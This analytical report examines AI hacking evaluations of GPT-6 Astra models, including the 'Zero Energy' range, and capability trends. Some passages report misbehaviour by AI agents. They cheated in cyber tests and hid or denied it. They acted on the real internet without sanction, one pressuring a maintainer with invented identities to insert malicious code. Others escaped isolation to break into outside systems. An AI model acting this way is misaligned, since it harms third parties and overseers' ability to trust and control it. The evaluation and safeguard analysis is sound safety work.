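The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much Astra relied on memory, because the scoring probably changed too. Since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the figure can't be a count of flaws exploited in at least one attempt. It looks like an average over repeated attempts, which is stricter than taking the best of five. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

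The comparison between the models is more informative. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old flaws and seven times as high on the recent ones. If Astra's advantage had come mostly from remembering old flaws, it should have shrunk on the recent ones. The old test left little room for improvement, though, and may also have overstated Sol's ability.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system. *ExploitGym* (2026) explains that each task gives the agent a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and the agent must turn these into an exploit that runs code without permission. In the version OpenAI used, the model gets no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. Astra failed more than half the tasks. Even GPT-6 Cyber, the specialist version, scored only 48.5%, according to Bot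 Mutiny.

Starting from a known flaw makes these tests easier to mark, but it leaves out half of what the Critical definition requires, which is finding the flaw. In Sandbox Bench, the model has to find the flaw itself. OpenAI modelled the targets on the kind of software it uses internally, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days, so the model is very unlikely to have read about them. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and Sol into one. However, this software is only a first layer of defence, and OpenAI relies on stronger barriers behind it.

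The evidence closest to the definition came from two long assessments in which OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit zero-days in a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI supplied the source code and standard research tools, and let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer Astra.

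Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had given it lacked some of the security measures in the official public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

These results show a model finding the flaws and using them without human guidance. But the definition requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two. OpenAI withheld the product names to protect people whose software may still have the flaws, so outside researchers can't easily judge how hard the targets were.

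### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a much larger set of targets, its FrontierCyber suite of 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Much as in Zero Energy, each challenge gives the model a security objective but has no planted flaw or set path to the goal. Success may require a zero-day or a known flaw that matters in a realistic configuration.

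Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol 34. Irregular had grouped them in advance by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels were a poor predictor of the models' results. Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Medium than on Easy, and slightly better again on Hard. Models may not find the same things difficult as human experts do, so a "Hard" label is a poor guide to how safe a product is from these models.

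The Elite group does seem to be different, though OpenAI says it contains only seven challenges. Astra failed all seven, which would have had only about a 3% chance of happening if its success rate there were 39%, as on Hard. But these failures don't show that Elite targets are out of reach, because the 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate is still about 35%.

Astra's successes included serious zero-days. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines any code that gets in. With ordinary settings, an attacker would also need a way past the sandbox.

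Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, is closer to Zero Energy in form. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from Sol's 27%, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but it solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. So AISI's hardest range may not be harder than other organisations' tests, although different limits on time and tokens could also explain the difference in success rates.

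### Does "hardened" mean the same in both?

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But Astra broke into a hardened network at AISI in every run it finished. Both organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, so the newer GPT-6.2 Astra can't explain the disagreement.

They were probably describing different things. AISI's hardened target was a whole company network. An attacker may get into such a network by exploiting how its many computers, accounts and settings fit together, without defeating the strongest product in it. FrontierCyber mostly tests the model against particular products. A browser maker can spend years adding layers of protection to a single program, and an attacker who wants full control has to get through all of them.

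Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" or say how many of its 226 challenges include such targets. The browser with its sandbox off suggests that the phrase means a product with all its usual protections running. If so, Zero Energy could be well hardened by the standards of company networks without requiring the models to defeat any target that Irregular would call fully hardened.

This explanation doesn't resolve the conflict with OpenAI's own assessments, in which Astra defeated the official release of a hardened browser. OpenAI and Irregular may have tested different targets, and their test conditions differed. OpenAI supplied source code, web access and dozens of helper agents, whereas Irregular ran its tests without the public internet, and a model that fails with limited resources may succeed with more. Gooding rightly warns against combining the two sets of results, since Irregular's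 tests neither confirm nor refute what OpenAI saw.

Whether Astra meets the zero-day condition therefore depends heavily on how one interprets "many" and "hardened". Astra can clearly find unknown flaws and exploit them without guidance, and several of its targets were important products. But there are few published successes against fully protected products, and OpenAI reported them itself.

Zero Energy makes it easier to argue that the models meet the condition about whole attacks. AISI, an outside body, set the goal, gave no help and saw both Astra models complete the attack and gain administrative control. Because OpenAI requires only one of the two conditions, doubts about browsers and operating systems would not by themselves overturn the rating. But the condition about whole attacks refers to hardened "targets" in the plural, and AISI has reported these models' results on one such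 network.

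## How far can the result be trusted?

To meet OpenAI's condition for whole attacks, a model must carry one out from start to finish. The builders of Zero Energy made a mistake that let the models skip part of the start. AISI has published this and several other limits of the test. Some made the network easier to break into than a real one, and others could have made it easier or harder.

### A head start inside the network

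Zorz reported that a network configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems without first taking over one of the company's outward-facing computers. According to Thesis9, AISI considers that the agents effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if they already had access to part of the internal network and could try to go further from there.

The error made the test easier, so it may have raised the success rate and probably shortened the runs. To see what it leaves unknown, it helps to divide an attack into two stages, getting a foothold and then going from there to the target:

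P(whole attack) = P(foothold) × P(target, given a foothold)

Zero Energy mostly measured the last factor, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lower bound of about 78% applies only to that factor. If the model could get a foothold from outside half the time, the lower bound for the whole attack would be about 39%. If it could never get one, the chance of success would be zero. The 12 successes provide almost no information about how often it could get one.

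An intruder who has taken over an employee's computer can usually open the same files and use the same services as that employee. The agents could send messages to internal systems but couldn't log in to them, so their head start may have been smaller than "assumed compromise" suggests.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same network, with the same error, and failed every time. The error alone was therefore not enough to solve the range, although Sol may never have exploited it. The error affects the comparison between the models less than it affects their success rates, because all three had the same chance to exploit it.

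AISI plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the range by testing models from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If a model reached the target from the inside but not from the outside, AISI would learn that the outer defences had stopped it.

If every model that starts outside the repaired network fails, the result will be hard to interpret, because there may be no way in. Results for models that start inside will depend on what access they're given. Starting with a working employee login might be easier than the start the models had this time, in which case AISI couldn't compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

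### No defenders

Zero Energy was easier to solve because no security team watched it, and Zorz reported that no AI system responded to incidents either. Defenders who notice an attack can cancel a stolen login or close the route the intruder used, which undoes some or all of the intruder's progress.

How much easier this made the test depends partly on how much attention the agents would have attracted. They worked by trial and error, and failed attempts tend to leave traces, such as error messages and rejected logins. A defender would also have had a long time to notice them, since half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took at least 15.4 hours. But AISI gave the agents only an objective, so they had no particular reason to avoid detection. An agent told to do so might succeed but take longer.

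In Irregular's short challenges on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though the two models differed greatly in their ability to break in. A model that always succeeds on an unwatched network may do much worse on a watched one. Still, a 52% success rate would be useful to an attacker with many possible targets. Irregular's figures also don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

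The test also stopped at a point where many real attacks would continue. An agent finished as soon as it recovered the administrator's scrambled password, so AISI did not learn whether the agent could have kept its access after the company changed its passwords or rebuilt its computers, or whether it could have caused serious damage. An administrator has the technical power to cause such damage, but the harm would also depend on the company's backups and how quickly its staff reacted. Stopping there doesn't make the success rate too high or too low.

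### Missing protections and updates

Zorz lists two other weaknesses in the network's defences. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal the logins stored on a computer, even for an intruder who controls it. These protections run a small part of Windows in a separate virtual machine, and they didn't work well on the range's computers, which were already virtual machines.

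A company with ordinary physical computers would not have this problem. The missing protections probably made Zero Energy easier, but how much easier depends on whether the models stole stored logins.

The network's security updates also dated from before September 2026, so its systems were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. This helps an attacker who knows what the later updates fixed. A human attacker could read the announcements, but the agents had no internet access, and GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before the missing updates came out. GPT-6 Astra would have had to discover the flaws by itself, so the outdated systems probably helped it less than they would have helped a person. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and may have learned from more recent data.

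Many real companies take longer than two months to install updates, so Zero Energy may have been better maintained than their networks. But it was less secure than the network of a company that installs every update promptly, which is what a hardened network should resemble.

### A small, tidy network

Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks. Its Windows systems are split into three separate groups, for general company work, network management and research, and all run on the fictional company's own computers. AISI acknowledged that such a network is "unusual today", because most organisations rely on outside cloud providers for logins, security tools and other services. The network also has no real users and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate.

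As Thesis9 points out, these differences made the range both harder and easier. The agents had fewer ways in, with no employees to deceive and no forgotten server to find, but they also had less to search and were less likely to spend days on computers that led nowhere.

A simple calculation shows why the overall effect of size is uncertain. Suppose that k of a network's N computers have a usable weakness, and that an attacker checks the computers in random order. The average number of checks needed to find the first weak one is:

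(N + 1) / (k + 1)

In a network of 50 computers where one is weak, the attacker needs about 26 checks on average to find it. With 500 computers and one weak one, the average rises to about 251. But if 10 of the 500 are weak, the average to find one is only about 46.

A network ten times as large is therefore much harder to search only if the number of weaknesses doesn't grow with it. In most companies it probably does, because more computers mean more old software and more people making mistakes. The numbers are only illustrative, since real attackers don't search at random and are usually trying to reach a particular computer.

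It is unclear whether the models would find cloud systems easier or harder to attack than the test network. A large cloud provider may watch for intruders more closely than its customers could, but an attacker can often try a cloud login from anywhere in the world. AISI would need to test the models on a cloud network to find out.

### "A floor, not a ceiling"

Most of these limits are reasons to expect less from the models outside the test. But Thesis9 reported that AISI also called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than they did in Zero Energy.

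The argument is that a success proves a model has an ability, at least in those conditions, but a failure like Sol's doesn't prove that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the same argument about AI tests in general, and describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a model can do.

According to Zorz, AISI expects that a better program around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. Larger token budgets helped recent models in AISI's earlier tests. The agents also worked without internet access, which nearly every real attacker has.

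But GPT-6.2 Astra had already succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A larger budget could hardly improve that, though a better program or a skilled human might make the model faster. All three might also let it break into a harder network. Zero Energy can't show how much harder, because the model already succeeded in every run. AISI's belief is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from other tests.

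AISI did not measure how much the models could assist a human attacker, so the effect of human involvement is a particularly large unknown. An expert might recognise a dead end hours before the model did, while a beginner might add nothing or interrupt a model that was doing well.

A model that can break into Zero Energy can presumably break into a similar network that is easier in some respects and harder in none. Few real companies have such a network. A typical company has more neglected equipment than Zero Energy, which makes an attack easier, but it also has staff who might notice an intrusion. So a model might succeed against such a company nearly every time or hardly ever.

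*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* also cautions that it is unclear how well a capability shown in one context will carry over to another. A climber who gets up a 20-metre wall on a dry day may well be able to climb 30 metres, but could still fall off a 10-metre wall in the rain. Similarly, AISI may have underestimated what the models can do, but a reader who applies the success rate it measured to a well-defended company may greatly overestimate the models' chances.

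### Could a success have been a cheat?

Even as a floor, the result can be trusted only if the models really did what they appeared to do. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models studied sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. AISI defined cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal through an action that was outside the task's scope or against the rules. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking computers that were not part of the test.

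AISI found attempts to cheat by having another language model read the record of each run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. These figures include failed attempts. The true rates may be higher, since the model reading the records could have missed some.

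The study came out before either Astra model and found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so Sol's rate is only a rough guide to theirs. In later, separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. That gives little reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to keep more strictly to the limits of a task.

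Cheating rates from other tests can't rule out that the Astra models attempted to cheat in all 23 of their successful runs on Zero Energy. At Sol's rate, about three of those runs would include an attempt (23 × 0.126 ≈ 2.9), and if the runs were independent, it would be extremely unlikely for all 23 to include one. But every run took place on the same network, and a single easy shortcut in it could have led the models to attempt to cheat each time.

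It is also less obvious what counts as cheating on Zero Energy. AISI's definition covers solutions that a task was not meant to permit, but this range had no intended solution. It is more useful to distinguish weaknesses in the fictional company from weaknesses in the equipment AISI used to run the test. For example, if an agent had found the administrator's secret in a file left over from building the range, its success would not have been evidence about attacks on companies.

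The configuration error is a borderline case. Real companies make such errors too, but this one gave the agents a different starting position from the one AISI wanted to test. AISI kept the successes and described the starting position to reflect the error. This seems reasonable, because the agents still had to reach the target from there, which Sol couldn't do.

An agent could not have guessed the secret, because it is a 128-bit scrambled Windows password with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. It also could not have looked up a solution, because internet access was off throughout and nobody had published one. It could still have obtained the real secret by an illegitimate route within the test environment, and checking for that requires reading the record of what it did.

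AISI wrote in July that it manually reviews these records for all the capability tests it publishes, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. The same practice should apply to Zero Energy. AISI also said that, as far as it knew, no model had cheated without being caught. This is reassuring, but AISI can't know about cheating that its reviewers missed, and it admits that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

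Reviewing Zero Energy must also have been a lot of work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, although much of that would have been the model rereading earlier parts of the run. The reviewers couldn't have relied on asking the model whether it had cheated, because models in the July study did not reliably admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not reliable either. The Decoder reported that Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

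According to AISI, cheating has already significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

### The July incident and the changes that followed

A week after publishing the study, AISI discovered that models had taken unsanctioned actions on the real internet during its testing, and it stopped its highest-risk cyber tests as a result. It had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

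In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sealed environment that separates AISI's tests from its other systems.

The agents did these things while trying to solve the range. OpenAI reported that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named some systems as off limits, but had not explained how they could use the internet. OpenAI also reported that the task did not require Sol's two actions.

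One of the several causes AISI listed for the July incident is relevant to Zero Energy. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. Similarly, in its earlier cheating study, a model given an accidentally unsolvable task tried to get into AISI's testing systems. Nobody knew beforehand whether Zero Energy could be solved, so it may have encouraged the same behaviour. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the July incident, because some agents went beyond their limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

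AISI had made its three security changes by 1 October:

- **Internet access:** AISI's staff now have to justify internet access for a test, whereas many earlier tests had it by default.
- **Monitoring:** The new live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, AISI's general security monitoring had noticed the unusual traffic only after the agent had acted.
- **Test design:** AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limits in advance what it could do. It also promised more checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works.

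Turning off the internet for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy protected the public and also made the statistics more reliable. The calculation behind the 78% assumes that runs are independent of each other. In the July incident, about six weeks earlier, the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and other material on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The agents on Zero Energy could not have helped each other in this way.

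The new checks on test design were less suited to Zero Energy, which had no intended route for AISI to verify, and the configuration error still got into the tests. Such errors are common. In July, Irregular meant to run hacking challenges without internet access but connected the models to it by mistake, according to OpenAI. One model then broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Zero Energy could therefore contain another unnoticed error.

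A few undetected cheats would not change the main finding. If three of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes turned out to be cheats and AISI counted them as failures, the lower bound on its success rate would fall from about 78% to 47%, but the model would still have broken in nine times. A hidden fault that helped every run would matter more, because it could affect all 23 successes, and further runs on the same network would repeat it. AISI would be more likely to find such a fault by reading the records closely or by testing the models again on the rebuilt range.

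## How quickly did AI models reach this point?

In the spring of 2024, the best AI models could barely finish beginner-level hacking tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. No model solved an expert-level capture-the-flag task until April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, solved 73% of these tasks and became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks. GPT-6 Astra, which went on to solve Zero Energy, came out five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

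### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network but no login credentials. Its goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The designers built in a 32-step route to that database, beginning with a survey of the network.

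The figure of about 20 hours for a human expert is AISI's estimate, not the result of timing people.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An attack on these computers could do physical damage, whereas The Last Ones is about stealing data. Cooling Tower also includes ordinary IT systems, and Mythos Preview got stuck on those in April. AISI pointed out that this failure therefore didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

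Both ranges lacked active defenders. AISI wrote in April that such ranges would soon be so easy that results on them would no longer separate the strongest models or reveal trends, and it planned new ones with active monitoring, endpoint protection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection, but nobody responds to incidents.

### The results from April to July

Three sets of results in about a month took the two ranges from unsolved to solved:

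| Date (2026) | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | Not solved |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs | Not solved |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the result as 3 of 10. The difference hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one.

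GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview were also close on single tasks. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, which The Decoder reported was within the margin of error. AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 73%. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached roughly the same level within weeks of each other, so the jump probably did not come from a technique known only to Anthropic.

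The newer Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after further development. Its improvement from three solves to six could be partly luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The first solves of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release, so a timeline based only on release dates can miss progress.

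AISI next published results in July, for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Neither model matched Mythos Preview's April results.

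AISI does not appear to have published scores on The Last Ones for the summer's strongest closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves a gap in the record just before Zero Energy. A score for Sol would have been especially useful because it failed on Zero Energy but might have completed The Last Ones every time.

### Measuring progress on a range that no model finishes

Until April, no model had completely solved The Last Ones, so AISI compared models by how many of the 32 steps they completed on average per run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

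Mythos Preview's results varied widely between runs. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three successful runs account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's higher average therefore came mostly from the three runs it completed.

Steps also differ in difficulty. One step may take a minute, while the next may require an idea the model never has. A model that averages 16 of the 32 steps may be only one idea short of finishing, so it isn't necessarily half as good as one that completes them all. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, which make it easier to see where models get stuck.

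AISI notes that a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may have the skill but be unable to keep a long plan going. The step where it stalled doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for real attacks because a human expert could help a model past one difficult step, but would have to supervise a model that kept losing track of its plan.

AISI plots the average number of steps a model has completed against the tokens it has used, up to 100 million per run. This lets readers compare models after the same number of tokens, such as 1 million or 10 million. Otherwise, a model with a large token budget could look better than a more capable model with a small one.

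More tokens helped every model that AISI tested this way. During a long attack, an agent often tries something that fails. A larger budget lets it try something else and examine more of the network before choosing a target. Extra tokens help much less if the agent repeats the same mistake, which may be why AISI found that recent models benefited most from higher limits.

Long runs create another problem, because an agent's history eventually becomes too long for the model to read at once. AISI's tests handle this with context compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a shorter version. The agent can then continue, but it may lose a detail it needs later.

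Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker using more tokens might have beaten its score of 3 out of 10 with the same model. The comparison with older models is also less certain at high token limits, because AISI ran Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times each up to 10 million tokens but only five times each up to 100 million.

### How fast the models are improving

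AISI couldn't calculate a trend from only two ranges, so it used its larger collection of short hacking tasks. It estimated how long a human expert would need for each task, then worked out the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time. This length is the model's time horizon. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long the model works on it. This measure is imperfect because some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for models, and some that take people a long time are easy for them.

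AISI describes progress by the number of months it takes the time horizon to double. If the doubling time is d months, then over t months the time horizon grows by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

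Other groups have reached broadly similar results. METR estimates time horizons for software engineering, which overlaps with hacking but is broader. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, applied METR's method to hacking and tested ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Skill | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
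|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, since late 2024 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, since late 2024 | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Lyptus, like AISI, found that progress had sped up. The three groups' estimates aren't fully independent, because they all compare models with human working times, and an error in that approach could affect every estimate. But all three estimates would be very hard to reconcile with a doubling time of several years.

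AISI's figure also doesn't depend on a single unusual model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times are weaker evidence, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Growing from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 4.9 doublings, or roughly 23 months at AISI's faster rate. Mythos Preview arrived about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the acceleration, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time and six tasks are a small sample.

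AISI couldn't say how far above the trend the new models were, because its tasks had become too easy. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so a model that completes every task could have a time horizon of 15 hours or 150. AISI had already limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, about a thirtieth of what GPT-6.2 Astra typically used on Zero Energy. Without this limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

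In May, AISI left open whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. By December, according to Thesis9, AISI said it had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

AISI's forecasts were repeatedly too low, which suggests a consistent bias, since a good forecaster would err in both directions. One possible reason is that an exponential curve fitted to past results assumes a constant doubling time, so it falls behind when the doubling time is shrinking. AISI may have learned from its mistakes, so its next forecast won't necessarily be too low. "No evidence of slowing" is also a weaker claim than a measured doubling time, which Zero Energy can't provide.

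### How much harder is Zero Energy than The Last Ones?

AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't quantify the difference. The clearest reasons to think it is harder are that it has stronger security controls and no planted route.

The Last Ones starts the agent inside the network without a login. AISI meant Zero Energy to start the agent outside the network, but the configuration error gave the agent access to internal systems, also without a login. The models that solved Zero Energy therefore skipped the same early part of an attack that Mythos Preview had skipped in April.

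Nobody can simply add up these differences, because each affects the difficulty in its own way. *RangeFactory* (2026), a study of automatically built ranges, shows how much the network surrounding an attack can matter. The study placed each of 287 attack chains, unchanged, in four versions of a network, making 1,148 ranges, and tested four models on them.

Going from the simplest surroundings to the most complex lowered the models' success rates by about 10 percentage points and made the median run take 71–84% longer. The models also did much better when the researchers told them which services to target and what known flaws those services had. So two ranges with the same attack chain can differ in difficulty, and the size of the difference depends on whether difficulty is measured by success rate or time.

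These runs lasted at most an hour, so the percentages don't apply to Zero Energy. Comparing AISI's two ranges is even harder, because they require different attacks. Which range is more difficult could depend on the model's strengths, since skill at recognising familiar weaknesses might help more on The Last Ones and skill at experiments might help more on Zero Energy.

AISI could learn more by running the same models on both ranges. If several models solved The Last Ones most of the time but Zero Energy only rarely, that would be good evidence that Zero Energy is much harder for models of that kind. Timing human experts on both ranges would also help. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown about 2.8 times in the seven months between Mythos Preview's announcement and the test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a human time for Zero Energy, no one can tell whether the Astra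 models are ahead of or behind that rate.

### From no solves to all solves

The contrast between Sol's failures and the Astra models' perfect records looks like an enormous leap, especially since Sol came out only about two months before GPT-6 Astra. But a small improvement can have a large effect on a long attack. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and that a model succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others and without a second try. Its chance of completing the attack is p^32:

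| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A model that improved from 90% to 99% per step would go from nearly always failing the full task to usually completing it, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only nine percentage points. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, the gap between Sol and GPT-6 Astra was only six points.

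This model is too simple to estimate how much better the Astra models are, because real agents can retry a failed step and nobody has published a fixed number of steps for Zero Energy. Sol may instead have failed because it could never get past one obstacle. In that case, the difference could be a single skill that Sol lacks. Knowing how far Sol got in each failed run would help distinguish these explanations.

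The leap could also be larger than it looks. GPT-6.2 Astra got the highest possible score, 12 out of 12, and Sol got the lowest, zero. The Astra models are therefore better at this task, but the scores set no upper limit on how much better.

The date of the result also doesn't reliably show when models became able to solve Zero Energy. AISI announced the first solves almost eight months after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, but it spent five of those months building the Zero Energy range. Sol's failures suggest that OpenAI's models became able to solve it between the July and September releases. There is no such evidence for other companies, because AISI hasn't reported Zero Energy results for any other developer's models. Anthropic reached the end of The Last Ones slightly before OpenAI, and one of its models might have been able to solve Zero Energy before GPT-6 Astra came out.

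## Who could use this capability?

The public can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the version that broke into Zero Energy. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and states that its results don't reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. As of December 2026, only OpenAI's staff, official testers and, to some extent, security professionals vetted by OpenAI can use something close to the tested version. More people will probably have access to this capability in 2027, when the NCSC expects that anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability.

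### What "safeguards disabled" meant

OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests, and it also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that check a model's use for signs of hacking and can block it. OpenAI can switch off a classifier for a tester without changing the model. Trained refusals are part of the model, so to reduce them OpenAI would probably have to supply a different version. Thesis9 takes "disabled" to mean that neither kind of safeguard was in the way. This fits the results, since a model that kept refusing to attack would hardly have succeeded in all 23 of the Astra runs that finished.

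AISI tests this way to measure the model's underlying ability, which stays the same when OpenAI adds a filter or somebody finds a way around one. The ability also matters because some people could use the model without OpenAI's safeguards, such as a thief who copied its parameters. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of Astra and similar models, presumably for this reason.

OpenAI also tests its own models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in 2026 in which such models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target that company. Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that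 the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incident. OpenAI based this view on tests it ran itself after the incident.

OpenAI made a similar distinction when The Guardian asked about Zero Energy. It said AISI had tested a pre-deployment version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that OpenAI had then launched the model with stronger protections against giving high-risk hacking help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. According to 凤凰网's account of the reply, OpenAI said these measures reduce the risk of misuse.

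In its reply, OpenAI didn't dispute AISI's result. The differences it listed between the tested and released versions were all in the safeguards and the rules for access, so "pre-deployment" doesn't necessarily mean that the public received a weaker model. AISI had switched the safeguards off, so stronger ones at launch wouldn't have changed its scores, though they do affect what an ordinary customer can do.

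### The protections on the public models

OpenAI describes three layers of protection against misuse of GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers that run while the model is in use, and later checks that look for abuse and disrupt it. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, which may reveal that a request is harmful even when its text looks innocent. For Astra, it put more work into the refusals and into connecting evidence from separate conversations.

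OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts it judges to be higher risk. The model refuses them some requests that it would grant to other customers, and the monitoring takes more context into account. Much security work is dual-use, meaning that the same help can serve a defender or an attacker. The text of a request may not show which of them sent it, so the account's history is useful evidence. However, a new account has little history, and an attacker may be using an account stolen from a customer with a good record.

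The later checks are most useful against someone who abuses the model repeatedly. OpenAI can close an account after discovering an attack, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so a review the next morning could come too late for the first victim. Live monitoring has a better chance of stopping the first attack, because an attack like the one in AISI's test takes thousands of actions over many hours, and any of them could trigger a classifier.

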